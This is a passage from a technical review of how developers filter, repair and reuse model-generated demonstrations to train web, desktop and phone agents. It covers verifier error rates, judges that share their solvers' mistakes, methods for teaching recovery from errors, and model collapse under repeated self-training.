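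An outcome check alone can keep attempts in which the agent reached the right answer without finding support for it. *DataTrace* (2026) studied agents that trace faults in data to their cause, and found that 27 to 33 percent of the attempts with a correct outcome lacked adequate supporting evidence. The study did not test whether such attempts make worse training data.

### How often verifiers agree with people

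Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with human labels on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B. In-house experts labeled 140 attempts at tasks from WebTailBench, a benchmark from Microsoft. Annotators hired through Browserbase labeled 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. The error rates for outcomes were:

| Verifier | False positives (140) | False negatives (140) | False positives (106) | False negatives (106) |
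|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, with GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The older judges did much worse on these two sets than in their original studies, where each matched human grades about 85 percent of the time. The WebVoyager judge was right 67 and 48 percent of the time. The tasks, the agent and the standard for success all differed from those in the original studies, so a judge's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on another developer's data.

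The false positive rate of 0.01 is uncertain. Rosset and colleagues refined the verifier over 32 experiments and measured progress on the same 140 attempts used to calculate this rate, so the verifier may fit them unusually well. The sample is also small, since the published rates imply that only about 59 of the attempts failed. Even a verifier that rejected all 59 could still wrongly accept about 5 percent of failed attempts in general.

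The labels for the other set were not independent of the verifier, because annotators first labeled each attempt on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their labels. The table uses the final labels. Against the initial labels, the verifier had a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.62. Of the 34 labels that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure.

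Many of these changes probably corrected real mistakes. One annotator had approved an attempt to find the cheapest used Porsche with certain features because the agent had set all the right filters, but the verifier identified a cheaper car in the results. However, a confident written explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong, and the revised labels were then used to grade the rival judges.

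Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design because the other judges didn't match it even with a better model. With GPT-5.2, the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate on the 140 attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Their tests suggest that the model matters too. When GPT-4o wrote and scored the rubrics, the Universal Verifier's false positive rate was 0.36. The near-zero rate therefore seems to depend on both the design and a strong model.

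### From error rates to bad training data

The false positive rate is not the share of bad examples in the training data, which also depends on how often the teacher succeeds. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that truly succeed, $f$ the false positive rate and $m$ the false negative rate. The share of failures among the attempts that the verifier keeps is

$$b=\frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f+s(1-m)}$$

Suppose the teacher makes 1,000 attempts and 400 succeed. With no filter, 60 percent of the training set would be failed attempts. With the WebVoyager judge, which has a false positive rate of 0.45 and a false negative rate of 0.24, the developer keeps 304 successes and 270 failures, so 47 percent of the set is failures. With the Universal Verifier, whose rates are 0.01 and 0.32, the developer keeps 272 successes and 6 failures, so about 2 percent of the set is failures.

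On harder tasks, the same verifier lets through a larger share of bad examples, because it sees more failures for every success:

| Verifier and error rates | Failures in the kept set if 40% of attempts succeed | If 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge (0.45 and 0.24) | 47% | 84% |
| WebJudge (0.22 and 0.33) | 33% | 75% |
| Universal Verifier, 140 attempts (0.01 and 0.32) | 2% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier, 106 attempts (0.08 and 0.31) | 15% | 51% |

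The published rates imply that only about 17 of Fara-7B's 106 attempts succeeded. The Universal Verifier would have accepted about 12 of these successes and about 7 failures, so more than a third of the kept attempts would have been bad examples despite a false positive rate of 0.08. Because precision depends on how often agents succeed, the precision figures in AgentRewardBench are not directly comparable with figures from a set with a different success rate.

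Human annotators also differ on which attempts succeeded. An expert on Rosset's team reviewed 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful and disagreed with 8 of those labels. In one case, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. Two developers with the same verifier could therefore measure quite different amounts of bad data if they rely on different human labels.

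### What a strict verifier throws away

In the example with 400 successes, the Universal Verifier discards 128 of them and the WebVoyager judge discards 96. If each attempt costs $1, a good demonstration costs $3.68 with the Universal Verifier and $3.29 with the WebVoyager judge. Avoiding 264 bad examples is worth paying 12 percent more, as long as the discarded successes resemble the ones that remain.

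A verifier may wrongly reject good attempts more often on some kinds of task than on others. Rosset and colleagues assigned an automated agent to improve a verifier, and the agent found that the verifier kept rejecting certain good attempts at booking hotels and flights. The booking agents had correctly stopped before paying but had not repeated all the details in their final message. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 20 percent of successful look-ups and 60 percent of successful bookings. If the teacher completes equal numbers of each, bookings make up half of the successes but only a third of the training set.

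The filter is also more likely to discard correct attempts at tasks with many constraints, because a judge that requires every constraint to be met has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks a satisfied constraint as missed 5 percent of the time, independently for each one, a correct attempt is kept 81 percent of the time with four constraints and 70 percent with seven. The kept attempts then skew toward easy tasks, even if the teacher does equally well on hard ones.

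Rules can also favor a style of answer. On WebArena, the experts in AgentRewardBench judged that GPT-4o had solved 42.3 percent of the tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3 percent. Under WebArena's rules, the success rates were 25.6 percent for GPT-4o and 29.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. A developer who relied on the rules would have picked Qwen2.5-VL, the weaker teacher, and discarded many of GPT-4o's successes.

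An outcome check also rejects attempts in which a website blocked the agent. A process score can keep the ones where the agent handled the obstacle well, which gives the student model examples of reporting a problem honestly.

### What filtering does to the trained agent

Cleaning made a large difference to the 4-billion-parameter BrowserForge model, and Tang and colleagues also measured how each filter affected its success on Online-Mind2Web:

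| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 25.7% |
| Unfiltered attempts | 24.0% |
| Rule filter only | 27.0% |
| Judge only | 29.0% |
| Rule filter and judge | 31.0% |
| Both filters, with rewritten reasoning | 33.3% |

The two filters kept only about 30 percent of the steps. Together they raised the score by 7 points over unfiltered data, or 21 of the benchmark's 300 tasks. Using both filters beat using the judge alone by only 6 tasks, so it is less certain that the rule adds anything to the judge.

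The score came from a small version of WebJudge, which also produces false positives. Tang and colleagues examined 100 attempts by their finished agent and classified only 11 as completed, whereas the judge had marked a third of the benchmark's tasks as completed. The absolute scores may therefore be too high, though the same judge graded every version of the agent.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) found a far larger effect in programming. The open model GLM-4.6 tried to reproduce changes people had made to real software projects. The same model judged each attempt against the human solution, gave feedback for up to three rounds of revision, and kept only attempts that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Before training, GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 across five benchmark scores. Training on its unfiltered attempts lowered this average to 0.205, while training on the filtered ones raised it to 0.421. On SWE-bench,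 a test of fixing software bugs, its score fell from 0.608 to 0.090 without the filter and rose to 0.618 with it.

This experiment is stronger evidence that bad demonstrations do harm than that good ones help. Most of the small gain came from a set of scientific programming problems, where the score rose from 0.062 to 0.169. On the other four benchmarks, the model trained on filtered demonstrations averaged slightly lower than the original model (0.485 against 0.491). The tasks were much longer than most web tasks, and the judge could compare each attempt with a human solution, which is rarely available for live web tasks.

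A filter can be so strict that it hurts the student's performance. Logeswaran and colleagues collected 150,000 attempts, of which only about 16,000 met every constraint. A student trained on these alone solved 25.0 percent of the tasks in BookingArena, the team's benchmark of 120 travel bookings.

Many of the other attempts had started well. If an agent entered the right city and dates but clicked the wrong button, the researchers kept the steps up to the point where it had met the most constraints. If an agent stopped too soon, they rewrote the task to ask only for what it had done. This gave them about 65,000 usable attempts, and training on them raised the student's score to 29.9 percent, or about six more tasks. A student that also trained on the failures reached 29.4 percent. These failures therefore seem to have done much less damage than the unfiltered attempts did in BrowserForge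 or daVinci-Agency, perhaps because they contained many correct steps.

The teacher, about 17 times larger, solved only 22.5 percent of the tasks. A student can do better than its teacher on average because the filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes.

### Fara-1.5's three acceptance tests

Awadallah and colleagues require an attempt to pass three separate tests before Fara-1.5 trains on it.

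The correctness test depends on the environment. On live websites, the Universal Verifier's process score must be at least 0.8, so the AirAsia attempt with a score of 0.77 would fail. In synthetic environments, the test uses the database comparison or a stored answer.

The efficiency test checks for repeated loops and unnecessary actions. A judge rates each attempt from 1 to 5, and the developers keep those rated 4 or higher. Without this test, the student could learn to finish tasks correctly but slowly. The test probably also removes some attempts in which the agent made a mistake and recovered.

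In the last test, the developers reject any attempt that crosses a critical point without approval. For each task, a judge asks whether the user has approved any irreversible step, whether the request gives all the details, and whether it includes the necessary personal information. The eight combinations of answers call for different behavior. If a user asks for a standard room from December 20 to 25 but gives no name or permission to book, the agent should fill in the dates, ask for the name and then ask before submitting. If the user has supplied everything and said "submit it", the agent should submit without asking.

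The correctness test for live sites uses the process score, not the outcome, so it passes some attempts that didn't give the user what they wanted. The teacher's results on WebTailBench, where a similar rubric judge applied the same threshold of 0.8, show how large this group is. The teacher passed on process in 79.6 percent of tasks and on outcome in 57.4 percent, so at least 22 of every 100 attempts passed on process but failed on outcome. Some of these are useful examples of an agent handling a blocked page properly, but others may end in a wrong answer, which the efficiency and critical-point tests are not designed to catch.

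### When the judge shares the solver's mistakes

Developers often use related models for several jobs, such as proposing tasks, carrying them out and judging the attempts. In BrowserForge, the same Qwen model proposes the tasks and judges the attempts, and the student is also a Qwen model. FaraGen1.5 uses GPT-5.4 to carry out tasks, and the Universal Verifier ran on GPT-5.2 in its main tests. In Lù and Reddy's study of teachers, Gemini 3 Pro did all three.

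A judge may overlook the same mistakes that the solver tends to make. Suppose 100 attempts to find the cheapest flight fail. In 10 of them, the solver assumed the flight marked "Best" was the cheapest, and the judge reads the label the same way. The judge accepts 9 of these 10 attempts but only 1 of the other 90. Its false positive rate is only 10 percent, but nine of the ten bad demonstrations contain the same mistake. A student is more likely to learn this consistent error than ten unrelated ones, and may pass it on if its own attempts later become training data.

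Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it shared them. A strong judge grading a weaker agent is usually in the same position.

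Researchers have also tested model judges for favoritism. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge conversations about customer complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family, though the effect was small for GPT-5. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) challenges such results. It repeated four well-known experiments and found that judges gave similar verdicts when another model's wrong answer replaced their own. Uncertainty about hard questions explained 89.6 percent of the apparent favoritism on average. Shared mistakes are therefore the better-supported concern, and they can occur even if a judge doesn't favor its own family.

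An obvious remedy is to require agreement from two different judges. Logeswaran and colleagues did this with a Llama model and a Gemma model, after using Llama models as teachers. If each judge has a false positive rate $f$ and the correlation between their errors on failed attempts is $\rho$, both accept a failed attempt with probability

$$f^2+\rho f(1-f)$$

If two judges each accept a fraction $f=0.2$ of failed attempts and their errors are independent, both will accept 4 percent of failures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different models in one collection of judges. With that correlation, both judges would accept about 8 percent of failures. The second judge would still be useful, but it would catch only about three quarters as many failures as it would with independent errors. Two copies of a judge that differed only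 in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, at which both would accept about 10 percent of failures.

Choosing a judge from another company does not reliably solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found no consistent benefit from mixing model families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for scoring and found that both kinds tended to make mistakes on the same items. None of these studies tested web agents, where screenshots may expose some errors that a text-only judge would share.

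Evidence from outside the models, such as a database comparison, is more dependable, although a model still has to decide which changes the user wanted. On live websites, the best check is to have people label a sample of the accepted attempts from each teacher and kind of task. The Universal Verifier's published error rates were measured on attempts by Fara-7B. They may not apply to GPT-5.4, which makes fewer mistakes, but its mistakes may be harder for another OpenAI model to spot.

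## What successful model-made demonstrations leave out

A strict verifier can remove most failed attempts from a training set, but the successful ones that remain still don't cover the full range of web browsing. A model-driven teacher uses only some of the actions a browser allows, and its successful attempts contain few mistakes. The student therefore gets few examples of using unusual controls or recovering from a wrong click.

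### People and models on the same tasks

On benchmark scores alone, the case for model-made demonstrations is strong. Gupta and colleagues had crowdworkers and an agent running on Gemini carry out the same tasks, then trained one copy of their model on 2,700 trajectories from each source. In a separate experiment, they trained copies on larger human and synthetic sets and on the two combined:

| Training data | Trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
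|---|---|---|---|
| Human, same tasks | 2,700 | 35.4% | 9.0% |
| Synthetic, same tasks | 2,700 | 53.0% | 16.8% |
| Human only | 28,000 | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| Synthetic only | 106,000 | 67.8% | 22.0% |
| Both | 134,000 | 68.5% | 21.4% |

The 28,000 human recordings were the most expensive part of the data, but adding them to the synthetic ones barely changed either score. The WebVoyager score rose by 0.7 points, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell by 0.6 points, or about 2 of its 300 tasks.

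Gupta and colleagues attribute the same-task result to detours in the human recordings and to the agent's access to the accessibility tree. They think the mixing result also arose because there were fewer human recordings, the human tasks were less like the benchmarks, and the thoughts differed in style. They suspect that people and agents approach tasks so differently that the model struggles to learn a single approach from both.

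The same-task comparison keeps little constant besides the instructions. The agent wrote its thoughts as it acted, while a model added the human workers' thoughts afterward, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference came from the clicks and how much from the reasoning. A cleaner test would have one model write the thoughts for both sets. The workers were also often new to the websites, so the result doesn't show that experienced users would make poor demonstrators.

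The mixing experiment has further problems. Gupta and colleagues wrote many of the synthetic tasks around WebVoyager's websites or modeled them on benchmark tasks. They also stopped every agent after 30 steps. An agent trained on human recordings, which average about 21 steps, will hit that limit more often than one trained on 11-step synthetic trajectories. The judge that selected the synthetic trajectories also graded the WebVoyager test, although the synthetic data also led on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge.

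The choice of tasks appears to matter a great deal. In the table, the agent trained on 28,000 human recordings did worse on WebVoyager than the agent trained on 2,700. The smaller set may have contained tasks closer to the benchmark's, but Gupta and colleagues don't discuss the difference.

### Actions that vanish from the mixture

The scores also don't reflect the loss of one action, scrolling within a panel. Users often have to scroll with the pointer over a shopping site's filter panel to reach its lower options. The agent trained only on human recordings scrolled this way, but the one trained on the mixture almost never did.

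As a rough example, suppose people scroll inside the panel 60 percent of the time when a long list of filters is open, the synthetic agent never does, and this situation is equally common in the human and synthetic data. Human recordings supply about 29 percent of the trajectory data in MolmoWeb's final mixture. If nothing in the input indicates which source to imitate, a model trained on this mixture will give scrolling inside the panel a probability of about $0.29\times 0.6\approx 0.17$.

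At 17 percent, the agent would still scroll inside the panel about one time in six, but the way MolmoWeb picks its output can remove that action altogether. Its default temperature of 0.7 favors likelier actions, which would cut 17 percent to about 10. MolmoWeb then considers only the most likely actions, stopping once their probabilities add up to 80 percent. Scrolling the whole page has about 90 percent by itself, so the agent would never scroll inside the panel.

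Gupta and colleagues report that MolmoWeb struggles with dragging and hovering, which an agent may need in order to set a price slider or open a menu that appears only on hover. Tang and colleagues left both actions out of BrowserForge. Its teacher can click, type, choose from a dropdown, scroll the view, press a key, wait, go back, open an address and finish, so its trajectories contain no examples of dragging a slider for a student to learn from.

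A developer who chooses data by benchmark score would have little reason to keep the human recordings. A developer who wants an agent to handle sliders and scrolling panels would need to oversample the recordings that contain them, or give the teacher the actions needed to operate them and tasks that require those actions.

### Why kept attempts rarely show a recovery

Model-made data also has few examples of an agent noticing a mistake and undoing it. In the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), the phone maker vivo calls such data "success-biased", meaning it consists mostly of correct actions taken on correct pages. An agent trained on it learns how to continue from a correct page, but not how to recognize a wrong page or leave it.

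Suppose a teacher makes a mistake at each step with probability $e$ and undoes it with probability $r$, and that any mistake it doesn't undo ruins the attempt. Among the steps of successful attempts, the share that involve a mistake and its repair is

$$\frac{er}{1-e+er}$$

With $e=0.05$ and $r=0.3$, this is about 1.6 percent. A smaller student might make a mistake at 15 percent of its steps, so it would need to recover about ten times as often as the teacher does in the training data. Its mistakes would also differ from the teacher's. Filtering for efficiency, as Fara-1.5 does, probably makes recoveries even rarer.

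Errors compound on long tasks, so an agent that can't recover pays for each early slip many times over. Tang and colleagues sorted 100 Online-Mind2Web attempts by their finished 4-billion-parameter agent according to how each one went:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Finished or gave a final answer | 11% |
| Clicked the same spot at least 4 times with no change to the page | 29% |
| Went back at least 3 times | 22% |
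| Ended with at least 5 scrolls in a row | 20% |
| Met a CAPTCHA or other block | 9% |
| Ran out of steps without any of these patterns | 8% |
| Took no action | 1% |

Unproductive repetition accounts for 71 of the 100 attempts. Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent lacks a feedback signal more than a skill, because it fails to connect its actions with what the next page shows. When it presses "back", it seems to have noticed a problem, but then it often alternates between going back and scrolling without settling on a new plan.

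Success bias would produce this pattern, but the table doesn't prove that it did. Tang and colleagues did not sort the original model's attempts in the same way, so the model may have repeated itself before they trained it. The agent's input may also contribute. The agent acts on the current screenshot, which stays the same when a click does nothing, so a model that relies on the image alone gets no new information that would change its next action. The categories are also crude, since the benchmark's more lenient judge probably counted roughly 20 of the loops and other failures as successes.

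### Keeping a mistake in the record without teaching it

An agent that trains on every step of a messy but successful attempt also learns the missteps. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent for desktop software on its own successful attempts. Unless the researchers filtered out the redundant steps, the agent became fragile, gave conflicting actions for the same screen and clicked endlessly on the same coordinates.

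A better option is to leave the mistake in the context but remove it from the loss. Each step gets a weight $m_t$ of 0 or 1:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t\,\log p_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$$

In the flight example, a useful stretch of a messy attempt might look like this:

| Step | Page | Action | Weight $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Travel site's homepage | Click "Hotels" | 0 |
| 4 | Hotel search form | Note that this is the wrong form and go back | 1 |
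| 5 | Travel site's homepage | Click "Flights" | 1 |

The student reads about the wrong click when it learns step 4, but training never rewards it for making that click. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) applies this rule to agents that call software tools, and warns against treating every repeated action as a mistake. For example, reloading a page after changing a setting repeats an action but can show something new.

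Vivo's team does the same with attempts recorded on phones. If an agent taps a frozen button four times and then goes back, they keep the repeated taps in the history but remove them from the training targets, and train the agent on going back. They also collected about 5,000 examples of 14 kinds of interruption, such as expired logins and CAPTCHAs, to teach the agent to hand control to the user or close a harmless pop-up.

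Masking can only use recoveries already in the data, and successful attempts contain few of them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to produce more recoveries, mostly for desktop software, phones and robots.

### Asking an expert about the student's own pages

Most of these methods are based on DAgger, in which an expert labels the pages that the student itself reaches. If the student reached the hotel form by mistake, the new data would include that form with the instruction to go back.

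Labeling takes a lot of an expert's time. A thousand attempts of 20 steps each contain 20,000 pages, which would take a person about 167 hours to label at 30 seconds a page. After the next round of training, the student would reach different pages, which would need labels too. A strong model could label the pages instead, but its labels would be untested, because in DAgger the student can take its own action while the expert's label is only added to the training data.

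In the robotics paper *EgoRecovery* (2026), people staged typical failures and recorded themselves correcting them with their own hands. This produced more than 10 times as much usable recovery data per hour of human work as steering a robot. The closest equivalent for web agents would be to start a crowdworker on a page where an agent got stuck.

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) criticizes DAgger for relying on a human teacher to show each recovery. It instead trains a robot to predict the results of its actions and score them, so that when it goes wrong it can search for a way to recover by itself.

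### Finishing what the student started

An expert can also take over from the student and complete the task, which tests whether the correction works. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) describes such a system for desktop software, in which the expert is the student itself, given a page of hints. The paper comes from a team at three universities and StepFun, a Chinese AI company.

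In the first of four stages, the student attempts each task several times, and a program checks the final state of the computer. Gemini 3 Pro then reads the successful and failed attempts and writes hints that give a plan, the controls that matter, the traps to avoid and the signs that the task is complete. For a task to block third-party cookies in Chrome, the traps listed include choosing "Block all cookies" and confusing blocking cookies with clearing them.

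In the third stage, the researchers take the tasks that the student fails alone but completes with hints. They restart each one, let the student act without hints for $k$ steps, then give it the hints and let it finish. They repeat this for every $k$ from 1 to 20 because most failures begin early but at different steps. They add an attempt to the data only if the program accepts the final state and a judge finds no loops, unsafe operations or lucky accidents.

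Finally, the student trains on the second part of each attempt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}(\theta)=-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)$$

The first $k$ steps appear in the context $c_t$ but not in the sum. The context doesn't include the hints, so the student has to learn to act without them.

The team tested the method on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in desktop applications, including Chrome. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 32.7 to 55.1 percent, a larger Qwen model from 31.9 to 58.4 percent, and StepFun's own 10-billion-parameter model from 24.1 to 53.2 percent. Not all of these gains come from the recoveries, because the students also trained on successful trajectories from several more advanced models.

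Smaller experiments on the first round show more clearly what the method adds. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 39.9 percent with continuations collected without hints and 45.7 percent with full hints. Limiting the handover to a range of about five steps, such as steps 5 to 10, gave scores between 41.0 and 43.2 percent. Using all 20 handover points may work better partly because it produces more data.

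The researchers also measured recovery more directly. They took 142 tasks that the original Qwen3-VL-8B had failed, let that model act for up to 20 steps, and then had another model take over without hints:

| Model that takes over | Success after 1 step | Success after 20 steps | Average over 1 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3% | 47.2% | 63.3% |
| Larger Qwen student, after training | 59.2% | 42.3% | 50.3% |
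| Qwen3-VL-8B, after training | 42.3% | 37.3% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 12.7% | 26.1% | 18.9% |

The first column mostly measures how well a model does the task from the beginning, because little can go wrong in a single step. Claude scored 33 points lower when it took over after 20 steps instead of one, while the trained 8-billion-parameter student scored only 5 points lower. The StepFun team credits its training method for the smaller drop, but a model that starts at 42 percent also can't drop as far as one that starts at 80. The untrained model improved with later handovers, perhaps because the earlier steps had at least opened the right application.

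The method produces nothing for tasks that the student can't complete even with hints, so the hardest tasks still have no recoveries. It also restarts every task many times from the same state and lets the student make real mistakes. A synthetic environment allows this, but on a live website the student might send a message or change an account before the hints arrive.

### Rewriting failed attempts

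Vivo's system is designed to recover something useful from every failed attempt on its phones. It first checks whether the phone or the network caused the failure, then whether the task or the verifier was faulty, and attributes the failure to the agent only if neither check explains it. This order prevents a lost connection from producing a "correction" for an agent that did nothing wrong.

Failures that are the agent's fault go one of three ways:

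- If a single step went wrong, a stronger model writes the right action for that step, and a person takes over when the model is unsure.
- If the task was too ambitious, a model rewrites it to match the part the agent completed. One agent compared the price of headphones on two shopping sites but couldn't order them because the account had no payment method, so the task became comparing the prices.
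- If the same error keeps recurring, a model writes new tasks that target it. An agent that tends to ignore some of its filters might have to find a restaurant that meets three conditions at once.

These repairs reduce success bias less than vivo's description suggests. When a model corrects step 8, the agent is still on the page it had reached after seven correct steps, so the new example teaches it to avoid the mistake, not to recover from it. Shortening a task also produces another flawless demonstration, much like the task rewriting by Logeswaran and colleagues. Vivo acknowledges that it can't build a full sequence of error, diagnosis and recovery from a stored recording, because it can't return the phone to its earlier state. The agent has to produce such a sequence itself in a later round.

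The finished agent scored 84.9 percent on AndroidWorld, a public benchmark of phone tasks, compared with 71.1 percent for the model it started from. Vivo did not test the agent without the three repairs, so their share of that gain is unknown.

### Training on a preference between two actions

Fine-tuning can raise the probability of a good action, but it cannot directly mark a particular action as bad. Xue, Peng and colleagues use preference pairs to do this. They compare a failed attempt with a successful one at the same or an equivalent task and look for the first step where the two agents acted differently on equivalent screens. They call this the critical step and make two pairs from it.

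In the flight example, the first pair covers the page where the successful agent clicked the "Departure" box and the failed one clicked "Hotels". Clicking "Departure" is the preferred response. The second pair covers the hotel form that the failed agent saw next. The preferred response notes that the form is unexpected and plans a way back, while the rejected one is what the failed agent actually did, such as typing "Denver" as the hotel's location.

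The training method is direct preference optimization. If $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ the rejected one and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid c)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in the probabilities counts. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If training makes the good response four times as likely as before and the bad one a quarter as likely, then with $\beta=0.5$ the loss falls to 0.22.

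On OSWorld-Verified, this stage added 3.21 points for a 32-billion-parameter model, about as much as the 3.13 points from training on its successful attempts. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the gains were 3.02 and 3.69 points. Failed attempts were about as useful as successful ones, though Xue, Peng and colleagues say raw failures are too noisy to learn from directly. The experiment used both kinds of pair together, so it doesn't show whether the agent learned to recover from the original mistake or only to avoid it.

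The search for the critical step can also pick the wrong step. Two agents may enter the dates and cities in different orders, both of which work. If one agent later fails for a different reason, the method may identify the order it used as the error.

### Scoring single steps from failed attempts

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works on live websites and replaces the expert's answer with a score. In each of 10 rounds, the student attempts 256 tasks, and the researchers store every page it reaches, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The student then proposes several new actions for each stored page. A process reward model scores each action using the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot with the proposed click marked. The score is 1 if the action would help with the task and 0 if not.

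Earlier methods of this type rewarded an action only if it matched the one in a successful demonstration. They penalized good alternatives and could not use pages from failed attempts, which have no such action to match. A judge can score actions without a reference, so it can score what the student might do on the hotel form.

Training then raises the probability of actions that scored better than the others proposed for the same page. With $G$ proposals and scores $r_1,\dots,r_G$, each proposal usually gets the weight

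$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the student is stuck on a button that doesn't respond. Six of its eight proposals are to click the button again, and two are to go back. The judge's input includes the earlier clicks, so it scores each repeated click 0. Going back then gets a weight of $+1.73$, and each repeated click gets $-0.58$. On an easy page where all eight proposals are right, every weight is zero, so the page has no effect.

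The weights are also zero if all eight proposals are wrong. If going back is the right action but the student would choose it only 2 percent of the time, there is an 85 percent chance that none of the eight proposals includes it, and the student then learns nothing from that page. Scoring can't supply an action that the student would almost never try, though hints or an expert can. The method could still bring back an action that is merely uncommon. Scrolling inside a panel, at 17 percent in the earlier example, would appear in at least one of eight proposals 77 percent of the time, as long as the student samples from its full range of options.

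He, Yang and colleagues tested the judge on WebVoyager by training only on pages from successful attempts, where the older rule also works. The original model scored 27.5 percent. Training raised this to 34.7 percent with the older rule, 36.6 percent with Qwen3-VL-4B as the judge, and 36.8 percent with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The small judge did about as well as the stronger GPT-5 mini, although it approved more than 70 percent of actions and GPT-5 mini approved about half. A judge that is too generous with every proposal for a page does little harm, because only the differences between proposals count. Since the test left out failed attempts, it measures the judge's quality, not the benefit of learning from failures.

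The browser never carries out the proposals, so the judge has to predict what each would do. Vivo's experiments suggest that carrying out actions during training may matter. Its phone agent scored 74.9 percent on an in-house benchmark after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on stored attempts lowered the score to 73.9 percent, while reinforcement learning on working phones raised it to 82.0 percent. The method of He, Yang and colleagues falls between these two approaches, because the student visits live websites in every round but its training doesn't include the results of the actions it is learning to prefer.

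### When ordinary training closes the gap

Recovery data may also matter less as the underlying agent improves. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a simulated household robot whose demonstrations contained almost no recoveries, so many attempts ended after one failed grasp. The researchers returned the simulator to states from failed attempts and wrote scripts to correct the errors. Training on these corrections raised the success rate at turning on a radio from about 50 percent to between 60 and 75 percent. On a picture-hanging task, the scripts fixed the error they targeted, but the robot still didn't complete the task.

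As the main training went on, the robot closed most of the gap without the extra data, and the researchers dropped it. They concluded that corrections were probably most useful for undertrained models. If the same holds for web agents, recovery data would help small, weak students most. To find out whether a stronger student needs it, a developer would have to compare training on recovery data with an equal amount of further training on ordinary demonstrations.

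## Why repeated training on a model's own output can go wrong

Some of the methods for producing recoveries train the student on data it generates, and PRO-CUA repeats this for 10 rounds. Repetition can cause model collapse, because a limited sample of the agent's own attempts leaves out some of the variety in its behavior. It can also make a faulty strategy more common every round if the verifier accepts that strategy more often than a sound one. For an agent that trains for a few rounds on thousands of trajectories, simple calculations suggest that the verifier's errors are the bigger danger.

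### How a model loses variety

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a process in which each generation of models produces output that pollutes the next generation's training data. At first the models lose rare cases. Later they converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

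Errors can enter because a finite sample misses something, because the model can't represent the data, or because training doesn't find the best fit. The simplest example has only sampling error. Suppose people's scrolling distances follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance $\sigma_0^2$. A model fits a bell curve to $n$ distances and generates $n$ new ones, the next model fits a curve to those, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is

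$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

The average $\bar x$ comes from the same sample, so it lies closer to the points than the true mean does, and the estimate comes out slightly too low. Its expected value is $(1-1/n)$ times the variance of the curve that produced the sample. After $k$ rounds, the expected variance is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2]=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^k\sigma_0^2$$

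The variance shrinks by 63 percent after 100 rounds with 100 distances each, but by only 0.25 percent after 5 rounds with 2,000 distances each.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias, and Shumailov and colleagues used this version in their theorem. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still goes to zero with probability 1. A bet that multiplies your money by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal odds behaves the same way. On average you break even, but one win and one loss leave you with 75 percent of what you started with. Most runs shrink toward zero, and a few very large ones keep the average up.

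Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. The probability that the standard deviation is still above a level $\epsilon$ after $k$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\,e^{-k/(4n-1)}$$

The number of training rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. Generating more data in each round than in the last delays collapse further, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

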